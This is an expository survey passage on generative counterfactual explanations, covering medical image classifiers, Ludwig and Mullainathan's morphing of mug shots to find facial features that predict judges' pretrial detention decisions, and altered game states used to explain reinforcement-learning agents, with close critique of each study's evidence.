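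Diffusion methods still use the distance penalty. In *MedDiME*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) alter skin photographs and chest X-rays by guiding a diffusion model with a weighted sum of a classification loss and two measures of distance from the original. They also restrict each change to the parts of the latent code where the classifier's gradient is largest. For changes between melanomas and ordinary moles, 96.6% of the altered images changed the classifier's answer. However, Zeng and colleagues trained the classifier for this purpose, and it takes latent codes as input, so the pictures do not explain an existing classifier that takes images as input.

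Kelly and colleagues object to explaining one black box with another, and add that artefacts of the search can be mistaken for the classifier's behaviour. The stroke scans illustrate the problem, since changing the search but not the classifier turned a meaningless image into one whose changes matched the lesion.

In *Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers*, Arudkar, Evans and colleagues (2026) restrict the explanation to changes in brain shape, which many neurodegenerative diseases cause. They then combine the explanations of individual scans to find the shape changes that a classifier uses across a population, so the conclusion does not rest on one or two chosen patients.

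## Defendants' photographs: what a predictor of judges' decisions had found

In most of the medical cases, doctors or the researchers interpreted the altered images. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan asked people recruited online to do this, then tested the features those people named on thousands of real photographs. The two economists wanted to know why American judges jail some defendants before trial and release others. They trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's mug shot and used gradient perturbation to find out what the network had learned from the faces.

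The network predicts the judge's decision, not the defendant's conduct. If untidy hair raises its output, judges probably jail people with untidy hair more often, but that is no reason to think such people are more dangerous.

### How much the face predicts

Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected arrest records, court decisions and mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, for January 2017 to January 2020. They used 22,696 cases for training and 9,604 for validation, and left another 19,009 untouched until a journal had accepted the article. No defendant appears in more than one set. The results below come from the validation set, in which judges jailed 23.3% of the defendants.

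The best model used the charge, criminal record, age, gender and mug shot, and reached an AUC of 0.780. A convolutional network that received only the mug shot reached 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5, so the network's improvement over guessing was 44.6% of the best model's. Measured by variance explained, it was 27% (0.03 out of 0.11). Neither percentage measures how much the face adds to the court records, because a photograph also shows gender and approximate age, which the records already contain.

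Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap in detention rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. The article's introduction reverses the two quarters, but its regressions show that detention rises with the prediction.

Some of what the network had learned was familiar. Its predictions were 11.9 points higher for men than for women, and they also varied with skin tone and with how competent, trustworthy, attractive or dominant a face looked to strangers. But all these features, together with people's guesses about whom the judge would jail, explained only 22.3% of the variation in the predictions. Holding them constant barely weakened the link between the predictions and the judges' decisions, so the network was also using one or more other features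 of the face.

### Why a heat map was not enough

Ludwig and Mullainathan tried a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the largest gradients. They tested it on a network they had trained to predict age, which everyone can recognise. The map for a typical face highlighted almost everything, since almost every part of a face changes with age.

Even a more selective map would not have shown the direction of the change, which someone needs to know to put the difference into words. For example, a map for a cat detector can highlight the whiskers without showing whether longer or shorter whiskers would make the animal look more like a dog.

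The drawback of comparing real mug shots of people with high and low predictions is that any two faces differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant. Suppose a face had 100 independent yes-or-no features and only one affected the decision. Two random faces would differ on about 50, so a viewer who picked out a difference would nearly always pick an irrelevant one. Altering one face along the gradient should leave far fewer differences to choose from.

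### Morphing a face

Moving pixels directly along the gradient changed the age prediction but produced an image that no longer looked like a face. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore used the borrowed-embedding arrangement. They trained a GAN on mug shots and moved its latent code instead of the pixels, which they call morphing.

The technical details come from an earlier version, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023), *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, a working paper whose settings may differ from those of the published article. The search starts from a random code of 512 numbers and repeats

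z ← z ± 0.1 ∇m(G(z))

where G is the generator and m is the predictor. One search adds the gradient until the predicted risk reaches an upper target, and another subtracts it until the risk reaches a lower target. The two final faces form a pair. Each search takes hundreds of steps.

Because the pairs start from random codes, they don't require GAN inversion, but they also don't explain the prediction for any real defendant. They show what tends to raise the prediction for faces the generator can produce. The starting codes also come from a restricted range that leaves out very unlikely faces.

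This generator has a second set of inputs, random noise that adds fine detail at several stages. A single stage can have as many as 512 × 512 noise values, nearly enough to control each pixel separately, so moving them freely would have taken the images off the data manifold. Ludwig and Mullainathan kept the eight earliest noise layers fixed and moved the last seven with steps a hundredth as large.

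A version of the generator trained only on men had a recall of 0.57, meaning that 57% of real mug shots were close to some image it could produce. This was better than the published figures for similar generators trained on ordinary portraits. The other 43% of the photographs had no close counterpart, and the predictor may rely on features found only in those photographs. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that morphing can reveal only what the generator can produce.

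Ludwig and Mullainathan worry less about adversarial examples, because they consider these very rare unless someone creates them deliberately. But following a gradient is a deliberate search, and it can find adversarial examples even in a generator's latent space. A better safeguard is to test the result on photographs that no search has altered, as they went on to do.

### A trial run on age

The researchers first tested the procedure on the age predictor. Participants saw 50 pairs of faces morphed towards different ages. They knew that the faces in each pair differed in some hidden feature, but not what the feature was. They guessed which face had more of it, learned the right answer after each guess, and earned five cents each time they were correct. After the first ten pairs, which were practice, they picked the older face 97.8% of the time. When participants described the difference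 in their own words, 81.5% of the descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

The trial shows that people can recognise and name a feature from morphed pairs when the predictor has learned it well. Age is an easy case, though, because the network classified people as above or below the median age almost perfectly, whereas its AUC for judges' decisions was 0.625. A weak predictor's gradient may reflect chance patterns in the training data as well as real influences on the judge, and the trial could not show whether people can tell the two apart.

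### From 13% risk to 41%

Ludwig and Mullainathan then morphed faces along the gradient of predicted detention. In their main example, one face has a predicted risk of 0.13, about half the base rate, and the other has a predicted risk of 0.41, nearly twice the base rate. According to a footnote, the average prediction for real photographs is 0.127 in the bottom quarter and 0.332 in the top quarter. The low-risk face is therefore typical of the bottom quarter, while the high-risk face is well above the average for the top quarter.

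The high-risk face is probably less unusual than this makes it look. The article's regression of the predictions on gender implies that they have a standard deviation of about 0.11 overall and an average of about 0.28 for men. The face in the example is a man's. If men's predictions roughly follow a normal distribution, about 9% of real men have a prediction above 0.41 and about 7% have one below 0.13. (With that much spread, the bottom and top quarters should average about 0.11 and 0.39. The footnote's two figures are 20.5 points apart, almost exactly the gap in actual detention rates, so they may be actual rates labelled as predictions.)

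On either reading, both outputs are within the range of ordinary photographs, unlike the score of 12 at which the dog was covered in whorls. Ludwig and Mullainathan chose the limits deliberately. Their targets in the working paper are 0.1 and 0.35, which they describe as falling in the bottom and top tenths of the predictions.

A face can be unusual even when the network's output for it is ordinary, however, just as the heavily tinted dog had an unremarkable score. The search could have reached a risk of 0.41 in a similar way, by changing some feature that hardly varies among real defendants.

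### What people saw in the pairs

Ludwig and Mullainathan left the interpretation of the pairs to other people, because researchers might see their own ideas in the images, as in an inkblot test. They showed 50 pairs to each of 54 people, who guessed which face in each pair had the higher risk and learned the answer after each guess. At first the participants did little better than chance, but their accuracy had risen by more than ten percentage points after 20 pairs and reached 67% after 30.

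Another group of people, shown pairs of real mug shots, was right only 51.4% of the time, even after practice. Ludwig and Mullainathan take the difference as evidence that morphing makes the relevant features easier to see. But guesses about morphed pairs were scored against the network's own ranking, while guesses about real pairs were scored against which defendant the judge had jailed. Even the network would get only about 62.5% of real pairs right, and probably fewer here, because the people in each pair were of the same gender, race and approximate age. A fairer comparison would use real photographs with high and low predictions, and score people's guesses against those predictions.

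When asked what differed between the faces, participants often used words such as "shaved", "cleaner", "shorter", "moustache" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who did not know the results sorted the comments into categories, and a comment counted only if at least two of them agreed. Nearly 40% of participants had commented on how well-groomed the person looked. People who had seen mostly different pairs from someone who named grooming were nearly as likely as anyone else to name it, so the agreement did not come from a few unusual pairs.

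Agreement among viewers shows that the feature is visible in the pictures, but it could still come from the generator rather than the predictor. Because of the factor J Jᵀ, a generator that produces stubble very easily would add it to many faces even if the predictor was only slightly sensitive to it.

### Rating the real photographs

The viewers could have been mistaken about the pairs, or the generator could have invented the difference. To rule this out, Ludwig and Mullainathan had 343 other people rate 32,881 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. If either had happened, the ratings should have been unrelated to the network's predictions.

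A defendant who looked one standard deviation better groomed had a predicted risk 1.74 points lower on average. Controlling for gender, age, race, skin tone and the other known features made little difference. Grooming explained only 2.5% of the variation in the predictions, but this is probably an underestimate because the ratings were noisy. Two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of just 0.14, so even an average of about 11 ratings is unreliable. After the usual correction for unreliable measurements, grooming would explain about 4% of the variation.

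This check addresses the fortuitous path, because a feature that hardly varies among real photographs would explain almost none of the variation in the predictions, even if it was prominent in the morphed faces.

A feature can pass both tests without affecting the network's prediction, because the generator learned from the same collection of mug shots. Suppose the network responds to tired eyes, and defendants with tired eyes are usually unshaven. A generator trained on their photographs may add stubble whenever it draws tired eyes. Stubble would then appear in the morphed pairs and also correlate with higher predictions on real photographs. To find out whether stubble itself affects the prediction, someone would have to change only the stubble on a real photograph and run the network again.

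The predictor is also imperfect, so a feature could be related to its output but not to judges' decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore compared the grooming ratings with actual decisions. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter.

### Looking for a second feature

Most of the variation in the predictions remained unexplained, so they ran the procedure again, this time trying to keep grooming constant. The obvious way is to remove the part of the detention gradient that also changes grooming. If g is the detention gradient and h is the gradient of a network that predicts grooming, the corrected direction is

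g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h

where g·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. A small step in this direction raises the predicted risk and leaves the predicted grooming unchanged.

Ludwig and Mullainathan rejected this method because it holds constant only the predicted grooming. Nobody had rated the synthetic faces, and collecting ratings at each of several hundred steps would have been impractical. The grooming network's predictions were off by an average of 0.63 points on the nine-point scale, on which real photographs had a standard deviation of about 1.

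Errors of that size can matter because they add up over many steps. The search always moves towards higher predicted detention, which goes with looking scruffier. Any scruffiness that the detention network detects and the grooming network misses stays in the corrected direction, so the search adds a little more of it at every step.

Suppose each step makes the face 0.005 points scruffier without changing the predicted grooming. After 300 steps the face is 1.5 points scruffier, or about one and a half standard deviations, and people looking at the finished pairs would probably have named grooming again. If the errors were equally likely to go either way, they would typically add up to less than 0.1 points.

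Ludwig and Mullainathan changed the training data instead of correcting the gradient at each step of the search. They matched each jailed defendant with a released one who had the same ratings for grooming and for skin tone, which is correlated with grooming, and trained a new detention predictor only on these pairs. Neither feature on its own predicts the judge's decision in the matched data, so the new network is much less likely to respond to either, and the search can follow its gradient uncorrected.

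Even after matching, the network can still respond to grooming, which could serve as a suppressor variable. In the working paper, Ludwig and Mullainathan add a final adjustment. They try random codes near the high-risk face until they find one with the same predicted risk whose predicted grooming and skin tone almost exactly match those of the low-risk face. This adjustment does rely on the imperfect grooming predictor, but only once, so its errors can't build up over hundreds of steps. They noticed that some of the finished pairs still differed slightly in grooming and perhaps in age.

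The predicted risk in the new pairs ranged from 0.07 to 0.27. This time 52 people looked at them, and about 22% of their comments described one face as wider, rounder or fuller, which Ludwig and Mullainathan call "heavy-faced". Defendants with heavier faces had lower predicted risk. Once again, a separate group rated the real photographs.

| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| How often it came up | Nearly 40% of participants | About 22% of comments |
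| Share of the variance in the network's predictions | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Predicted risk, per standard deviation | −1.7 points | −2.2 points |
| Share of the variance in judges' decisions | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Actual detention rate, per standard deviation | −2.0 points | −2.8 points |
| The same, with known features and the other new feature held constant | −1.0 points | −2.6 points |
| Detention rate, top quarter compared with bottom quarter | −5.5 points | −7 points |

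Heavy-facedness is more strongly related than grooming to both the predictions and the decisions, although people named grooming first. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the order in which people discover features depends on what catches their eye as well as on what matters to the judge. DeGrave and colleagues had the same problem with dermatologists.

The evidence about actual decisions is also much stronger for heavy-facedness than for grooming. Controlling for everything else in the table's sixth row halves the effect of grooming, leaving it only about two standard errors from zero. This may be partly because well-groomed people also look more competent, and the known features already included strangers' ratings of competence.

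Both features explain a tiny share of the variance in decisions, as does everything else about the face. The network's predictions explain only 3.3%. A difference of several percentage points in the chance of going to jail matters to defendants, even if nearly all individual decisions remain unpredictable.

The main results also held, at least qualitatively, in the 19,009 cases set aside at the start. This guards against a common problem, where researchers try many models on the same validation data and report the ones that work. These cases come from the same county, so they do not show that judges elsewhere respond to the same features.

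### Do judges react to these features?

Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. Nobody mentioned the defendant's appearance, apart from race. After looking at mug shots, a few brought up grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. These practitioners predicted the decisions from photographs about as well as the network did, but their guesses had little in common with the network's predictions. They evidently see something in the photographs that the network had not learned, and morphing faces with this predictor would not reveal it.

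Judges might use the face as a clue to risk. For that to explain the whole relationship between the network's predictions and judges' decisions, rearrest would have to rise almost twice as steeply with the predictions as it did among released defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are making errors. They admit that nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, and that police may base arrests partly on appearance.

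Another possibility is that judges respond to something else that correlates with grooming and face shape. The relationships remained when the researchers controlled for whether the arrest was for drugs and for how poor, mentally unwell or baby-faced the defendant looked to raters. But a judge also hears lawyers and sees how the defendant behaves in court, and the data include neither.

To test for a causal effect, they ran an experiment in which participants played the judge. Participants saw synthetic faces with randomly assigned levels of grooming or heaviness, paired with realistic criminal records. They were somewhat more likely to jail people who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced.

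In the working paper, the effects are 1.3 points for grooming (p = 0.055) and 1.9 points for heaviness (p < 0.01). (One sentence in its appendix gives the opposite direction, contradicting its introduction and the published article.) The two faces in a pair differed by an average of 3.7 standard deviations in grooming, or 4.4 in heaviness, so the effects are about 0.4 points per standard deviation, compared with 2.0 and 2.8 points among real defendants. Choosing between two faces on a screen is very different from a court hearing, so the sizes may not be comparable. The effects don't show that appearance accounts for the whole difference in detention rates.

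The morphs are another reason for caution, because Ludwig and Mullainathan concede that changing grooming or heaviness visibly changed other aspects of the face too. They suggest more direct tests, such as helping defendants tidy up before their hearing or varying the size of the screen on which a judge sees them. They claim to have found two hypotheses worth testing, and the evidence supports that claim.

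### Beyond faces

Economists and medical researchers have since adapted the procedure to other kinds of data. In *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, a lecture at the National Bureau of Economic Research, Dell and Rambachan (2026) divide it into four stages: scoring the data, contrasting high scores with low ones, having someone name the difference, and testing that named difference on new data.

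The closest successor they describe is a study by Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that reports a new marker of sudden cardiac death. Obermeyer's team trained a network to predict these deaths from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They then morphed the recordings and had people describe what changed. Their decoder was part of an autoencoder, so they could start from a real patient's recording.

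Text is harder to morph. A direction in a text embedding often mixes several concepts, and to have a language model rewrite a document, researchers would have to describe the feature they are trying to discover. Dell and Rambachan know of no clear example of morphing text along the gradient of a trained outcome predictor to generate hypotheses. In a study of child protection in Michigan, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared real case notes instead. They chose notes from cases that had similar risk according to administrative data but different predictions based on the text, and had a language model name the differences.

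The language model named five themes, which captured about 84% of the notes' predictive signal, measured as a share of the improvement in AUC over guessing. By the same measure, the known facial features and the two new ones together capture about 81% of the signal in the mug shots (an AUC of 0.601, compared with the network's 0.625), mostly because of the known features. But together they explain only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, which is a different measure, and Dell and Rambachan conclude that most of what the network detects is still unnamed.

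The 27% probably makes the unexplained part look larger than it is, because the network's predictions contain noise unrelated to judges. The named and known features explain 2.2% of the variance in decisions, and adding the predictions raises this to 3.9%. The predictions alone explain 3.3%, so about half of their explanatory power overlaps with that of the named and known features.

Describing a feature in words can lose information. Dell and Rambachan used a sparse autoencoder to analyse households' written explanations of inflation. Twenty of its features raised the explained variance in people's inflation expectations from 10.8% to 16.7%. When they had a language model name each feature and used the named concepts instead, the figure was 14.7%, so about a third of the gain was lost. "Well-groomed" may be a similarly loose label for what the detention network detects, since many of the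 words it was based on concern facial hair.

Dell and Rambachan also warn about testing many hypotheses at once. In one project they cite, only 13 of 3,296 machine-generated hypotheses remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. Ludwig and Mullainathan named only two features, whose simple relationships with judges' decisions are 4.6 and 6.5 standard errors from zero and would easily remain significant after such a correction. But the relationship for grooming would not remain significant after a correction for even two tests when the known features and heavy-facedness are held constant.

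## Game-playing agents: searching for the states that change a decision

A network that plays a video game has several outputs, unlike the network that predicted judges' decisions, whose only output was the chance that the defendant would go to jail. The meaning of an altered image therefore depends on which output the search follows.

### What a game-playing network outputs

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, a network that plays a game) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, such as points. Its input is the state of the game, usually the last few frames on the screen. Some agents output a policy, which is a probability for each possible action. Others output a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action and then keeps playing. These agents choose the action with the highest Q-value. Many agents also have a value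 function, which gives a single estimate of future reward for the whole state.

The estimates give less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, a point earned 20 steps from now counts as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36 of a point. A danger 100 steps away barely affects the estimate.

To change an agent's decision, a search has to raise one action's Q-value relative to the others. If a change to the screen raises the Q-value of "left" from 3 to 8 but also raises that of "up" from 4 to 9, the agent still goes up.

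### States with extreme estimates

In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) looked for game screens that make an agent's estimates very high or very low. They first tried activation maximisation from random noise, but the search often ended in local optima or in fooling images, which produce a high output but look nothing like the game. Blurring, random shifts and penalties on noise did not help, although they work fairly well on photograph classifiers. Rupprecht and colleagues think the agents' networks had learned features too simple to build a whole screen from. This is plausible because an agent that plays one game needs to detect only a few kinds of object.

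They therefore turned to the borrowed-embedding arrangement. For each game, they trained an autoencoder on 10,000 frames of the agent's play, using an embedding of 100 numbers. An ordinary autoencoder can leave out the ball in Pong with almost no increase in its error, because the ball covers so few pixels, so they gave extra weight to the pixels that most affected the agent's output. They also trained it to produce reconstructions that led to the same output from the agent as the original frame, and embeddings that followed a standard normal distribution.

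To test the autoencoder, they had the agent play from reconstructed screens alone. In Pong, the agent's average score was 14 with the real screen, −8 with an ordinary autoencoder and 14 with theirs. In Q\*bert, it was 64 with the real screen and 31 with their reconstructions, so the decoder must lose or distort something that this agent needs. Playing from reconstructions is a more demanding test than comparing a classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction, because mistakes can add up over a game.

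The search starts from a random embedding and follows the gradient towards one of several targets:

| Target | What the search does | What the state should look like |
|---|---|---|
| T⁻ | Lowers the highest Q-value | No action promises much reward |
| T⁺ | Raises the lowest Q-value | Every action promises a lot |
| T± | Widens the gap between the highest and lowest | The choice of action matters a great deal |
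| Single action | Raises one Q-value | That action promises a lot |

The plain maximum depends on only one Q-value at a time, so its gradient changes abruptly when another action takes the lead. Rupprecht and colleagues replace it with a weighted average:

soft maximum = Σ qᵢ e^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ)

For Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, this gives 1.58 when β is 1 and 1.99 when β is 5. A penalty keeps the embedding close to the standard normal distribution. Unlike the distance penalty used on the brain scans, this one keeps the result close to ordinary screens in general rather than to one particular screen.

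### Low oxygen and careless pedestrians

Many of the resulting screens made sense. In Kung Fu Master, the search for states where the choice of action matters produced a screen showing a player with little health left and enemies on both sides.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. When Rupprecht and colleagues raised the Q-value of "up", many of the screens showed little oxygen, which is reasonable. But low oxygen also appeared when they raised the Q-values of the other actions, and they concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. The screens alone don't establish this, because a screen with a high Q-value for "left" may have an even higher one for "up". Better evidence came from watching the agent play, since it usually died of suffocation rather than in collisions.

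Rupprecht and colleagues also trained an agent to drive a simulated car in a town where pedestrians crossed carefully. They then generated 16 scenes for which the agent predicted little reward. The scenes contained cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person, so the researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to avoid pedestrians. When they tested it in a town where pedestrians looked at their phones while crossing, the agent ran pedestrians over.

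The pedestrians may also be missing because of the generator. If it was trained on scenes from the careful town, it had seen few or no people stepping in front of the car, and it might have been unable to draw them even if the agent's estimate was very sensitive to them. As with the Seaquest agent, the pictures raised a suspicion, which a separate test confirmed.

Rupprecht and colleagues argue that reviewing a few generated screens is much easier than going through 10,000 recorded frames. But an investigator could also sort the recorded frames by the agent's estimate and look at the highest and lowest, which would all be possible in the game. The advantage of generated screens is that they include situations nobody recorded. In the driving scenes, 73% differed from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, though an impossible scene would also pass this test.

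### From an extreme estimate to ordinary play

A search for the highest estimate favours states where the estimate is too high. Suppose 10,000 states would all lead to the same reward, and the errors in the agent's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 3.9 too high. A gradient search can do worse because it moves towards anything that raises the estimate, including errors.

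Such a state may reveal a real weakness but not how the agent usually plays, because the agent may never reach it. The game's rules may make the state impossible, or the agent may play in a way that avoids it. If the submarine almost always surfaced with half its oxygen left, its Q-values at 5% oxygen would affect very few of its games.

To connect the two, an investigator would need to know whether the game can reach the state, and how often equally extreme estimates, or screens with the same feature, occur in recorded play. It would also help to start the game from the state and let the agent continue. If the agent's estimate is 50 points and it repeatedly scores none, the estimate is wrong. If it recovers easily from a state with a very low estimate, the apparent danger is not much of a weakness. This test requires a simulator that can start from any state, and a decoded screen may not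 contain everything the simulator needs, such as an enemy's speed or a hidden timer.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) avoid some of these problems by editing recorded states. Their agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe and compared the agent's value estimates for the four combinations. In 95.6% of cases, the estimate was highest when both were present, against 25% expected by chance.

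The result suggests that the network had learned the rule and was not just adding a separate value for each object. Such a sum would pass this test if every object raised the estimate, but extra equipment generally lowered this agent's estimate, apparently because a fuller inventory leaves fewer rewards to collect. A sum would therefore tend to favour the diamond without the pickaxe.

Naderi and colleagues also recorded 10,000 complete games, and 69% of them ended with the agent walking into lava. In 72% of these games, the value estimate was negative just before the agent entered the lava, and food, water or energy was almost always low. The agent loses reward when its health drops, but not when it dies in lava. When they trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava. The recordings show that the behaviour is common, which a generated state could not show.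 To judge how closely the behaviour follows from negative estimates, we would also need to know how often the estimate is negative when the agent stays away from lava.

### Changing one decision

Researchers can also start from a particular screen and search for changes that would have made the agent act differently. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) did this for Atari games in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Their agent's final layer computes the action probabilities from an embedding z of 256 numbers.

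The obvious approach is to move z along the gradient until the agent prefers another action, then decode the result. Olson and colleagues used this as a baseline, but the screens were unconvincing. Their full system works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. During training, a second network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and the encoder learns to make this impossible. The 16 numbers therefore keep mostly what is unrelated to the choice of action.
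2. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities together.
3. A separate autoencoder turns z into 128 numbers, w, which the search can change with less risk of reaching an embedding that the agent would never produce.
4. Starting from the original value w₀, gradient descent minimises ‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the new action.
5. The autoencoder turns the final w back into an embedding, and the agent's last layer computes new action probabilities from it. The generator combines these with the original 16 numbers to draw the altered screen.

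Like the gradient of a plain probability, the gradient of the loss in the fourth step is weakest when the agent is least likely to take the new action. The distance penalty may then stop the search before the decision changes.

A more serious limitation is that the generator never receives the moved embedding. The search influences the picture only through the probabilities of the six actions in Space Invaders. An agent might move right to dodge a bullet or to line up a shot, and the embedding could distinguish these reasons even if the probabilities may be the same. The generator then draws whatever usually accompanies such probabilities in recorded play, whether or not it affects the decision. The covariance-corrected step had the same weakness when it enlarged a dog's ears even though only the muzzle raised the score.

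Thirty people rated how real the Space Invaders screens looked, from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The average was 1.93 for the baseline, 4.00 for the full system and 4.97 for real screens. Olson and colleagues report that the difference between the full system's screens and the real ones was not statistically significant, but with a gap of almost a whole point, that is hardly evidence that people found them equally realistic. Some generated screens were impossible, such as one from Seaquest with two submarines, which no training frame contained.

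### The agent that could not see its own ship

In a second study, 60 people tried to identify a flawed Space Invaders agent. Olson and colleagues had trained it with its own ship hidden from view, and it still scored about as well as a normal agent. Participants first watched a video of each agent, then studied ten screens for each. Half saw altered screens from the full system. The other half saw real frames, each found by searching 25 million recorded frames for the one with the closest embedding where the agent took a different action.

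| | Generated screens | Nearest real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the flawed agent from the videos | 57% | 63% |
| Identified it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also named the hidden ship after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

After the explanations, the groups differed by 43 percentage points, or about four standard errors. The fall from 63% to 47% in the nearest-neighbour group could be chance. The nearest-neighbour frames were real, but often so different from the original screen that the important change was hard to find, because even 25 million frames don't always include a close match.

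In the generated screens, the flawed agent's ship never moved, while the normal agent's often did. Participants could therefore find the flaw by noticing that the ship stayed still, without learning what would change any particular decision. For the flawed agent, Olson and colleagues had doubled the usual weight on removing action-related information from the 16 numbers, to make the changes easier to see.

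### Whether the altered screen changes the action

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested whether agents take the intended action when given the altered screen. They compared Olson and colleagues' system with their own, which sorts recorded frames by the action the agent took and trains a GAN to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. Their method needs no gradient search and no access to the agent's internals.

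| Agent | Olson and colleagues' system | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, standard rewards | 28% | 59% |
| Pacman, rewarded only for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pacman, rewarded for avoiding ghosts | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 17% | 53% |

The true rates may be somewhat higher for both methods. The agents normally receive four successive frames, but Huber and colleagues repeated the altered frame four times, so nothing on the screen appeared to move. Even so, most of the screens that had helped people find the flawed agent probably did not show what would change its decision. Huber and colleagues suggest that the older system is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged, which was all that finding the flawed agent required.

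*GANterfactual-RL* is also far from perfect on this measure. It learns how frames that lead to "left" differ from frames that lead to "right", and some of those differences may have no effect on the agent. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that explain actions through altered states. It shows one screen from each system for the same Pacman decision. The older system erased the player entirely, while GANterfactual-RL left it partly visible.

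Huber and colleagues then asked people which objects mattered most to each of the three Pacman agents. The average score out of three was 0.8 for people who saw only ordinary screens, 1.18 with the older system's pictures and 1.65 with the new ones. Neither kind of picture helped people choose the best agent for scoring points or for surviving. Choosing the best agent also requires knowing which strategy works in Pacman, and an altered screen shows little about a strategy's long-term results. Participants weren't more satisfied with the explanations either, and some complained about visual artefacts.

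### Moving towards a stored example

*Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* combines generated and recorded states. The paper's autoencoder learns to reconstruct the state and to predict the agent's value estimate, the agent's confidence and the riskiness of the situation (the margin between the best and worst actions). The researchers compared three methods for changing one of these outcomes. The first retrieves the most similar recorded state with the desired outcome. The second moves the embedding in a straight line towards that state until the predicted outcome changes enough, and the third moves it along the gradient of the prediction.

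After the straight-line move, and after every gradient step, they adjusted the embedding to make the state more plausible. The adjustment reduces the difference between a decoded state and the result of encoding and decoding it again. The realism term in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* also relies on re-encoding.

The hardest test was a battle scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II, with 600 queries for each method:

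| Method | Average difference from the original state | Queries answered | Anomalous states, with the adjustment | Anomalous states, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest recorded state | 1,746 | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Straight line towards it | 1,235 | 67% | 4 | 20 |
| Gradient | 83 | 97% | 46 | 48 |

Following the gradient produced by far the smallest changes but also the most anomalies, such as partly drawn units. The adjustment hardly reduced them. Moving towards a real example gave fewer anomalies but failed on a third of the queries. How the latent space was trained mattered more for the gradient method than the adjustment did. When the autoencoder learned only to reconstruct states, anomalies rose from 46 to 107.

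The 97% is how often the autoencoder's own predictor gave the desired outcome. Huber and colleagues fed their screens to the agent, so their success rates are not comparable with this figure. A gradient search may exploit an error in the predictor that the agent doesn't share. The error might not show up as an anomaly, since the same autoencoder helps generate the state and judge its plausibility. The researchers did not test whether the states helped people.

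### States the agent can get to

The agent may be unable to reach a state that looks plausible. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) measures three properties that comparing pixels would not capture. Reachability is the number of actions needed to get from the original state to the new one. Fidelity is based on the probability that the agent would choose those actions. Stochastic certainty is the probability that the agent will still take the intended action when it arrives, given that the game may change at random along the way.

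Their method builds a tree of possible moves from the original state and picks a state that does well on all three. Every candidate comes from the game, so the method needs neither a decoder nor a gradient. They compared it with *GANterfactual-RL* in two small grid games, checking whether each state that *GANterfactual-RL* generated could be reached from the original within 20 actions. Almost none could in one game and none could in the other, Frozen Lake, although every state generated for Frozen Lake passed their realism test. That test required only a player and a goal, so the generator may have moved the ice or the goal, which no action can do.

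This is a serious fault if the explanation is supposed to advise someone what to do next. It matters less to an investigator who wants to know what a network has learned. A different arrangement of ice can't follow from the present game, but it may be common in other games. For the investigator, the state should be reachable from some ordinary starting position.

A search limited to reachable states can fail to find an answer. *RACCER* found one for only 75% of the queries in one game and 81% in the other, mostly because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action in those states. A generator always returns a picture, even when no such situation arises in the game. In a study with 121 people, those who saw reachable states predicted the agents' actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw generated ones. As in the Pacman study, the better explanations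 did not help people choose between agents.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) repeated the comparison with an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. It adapted *GANterfactual-RL* to take lists of numbers instead of images. The adapted method produced plausible states 82% of the time, compared with 100% for three versions of *RACCER*. The plausibility test was lenient, since a state failed only if it broke one of three rules, such as the rule that a station can't hold more bicycles than it has room for. The states from *GANterfactual-RL* also changed 69% of the features on average, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

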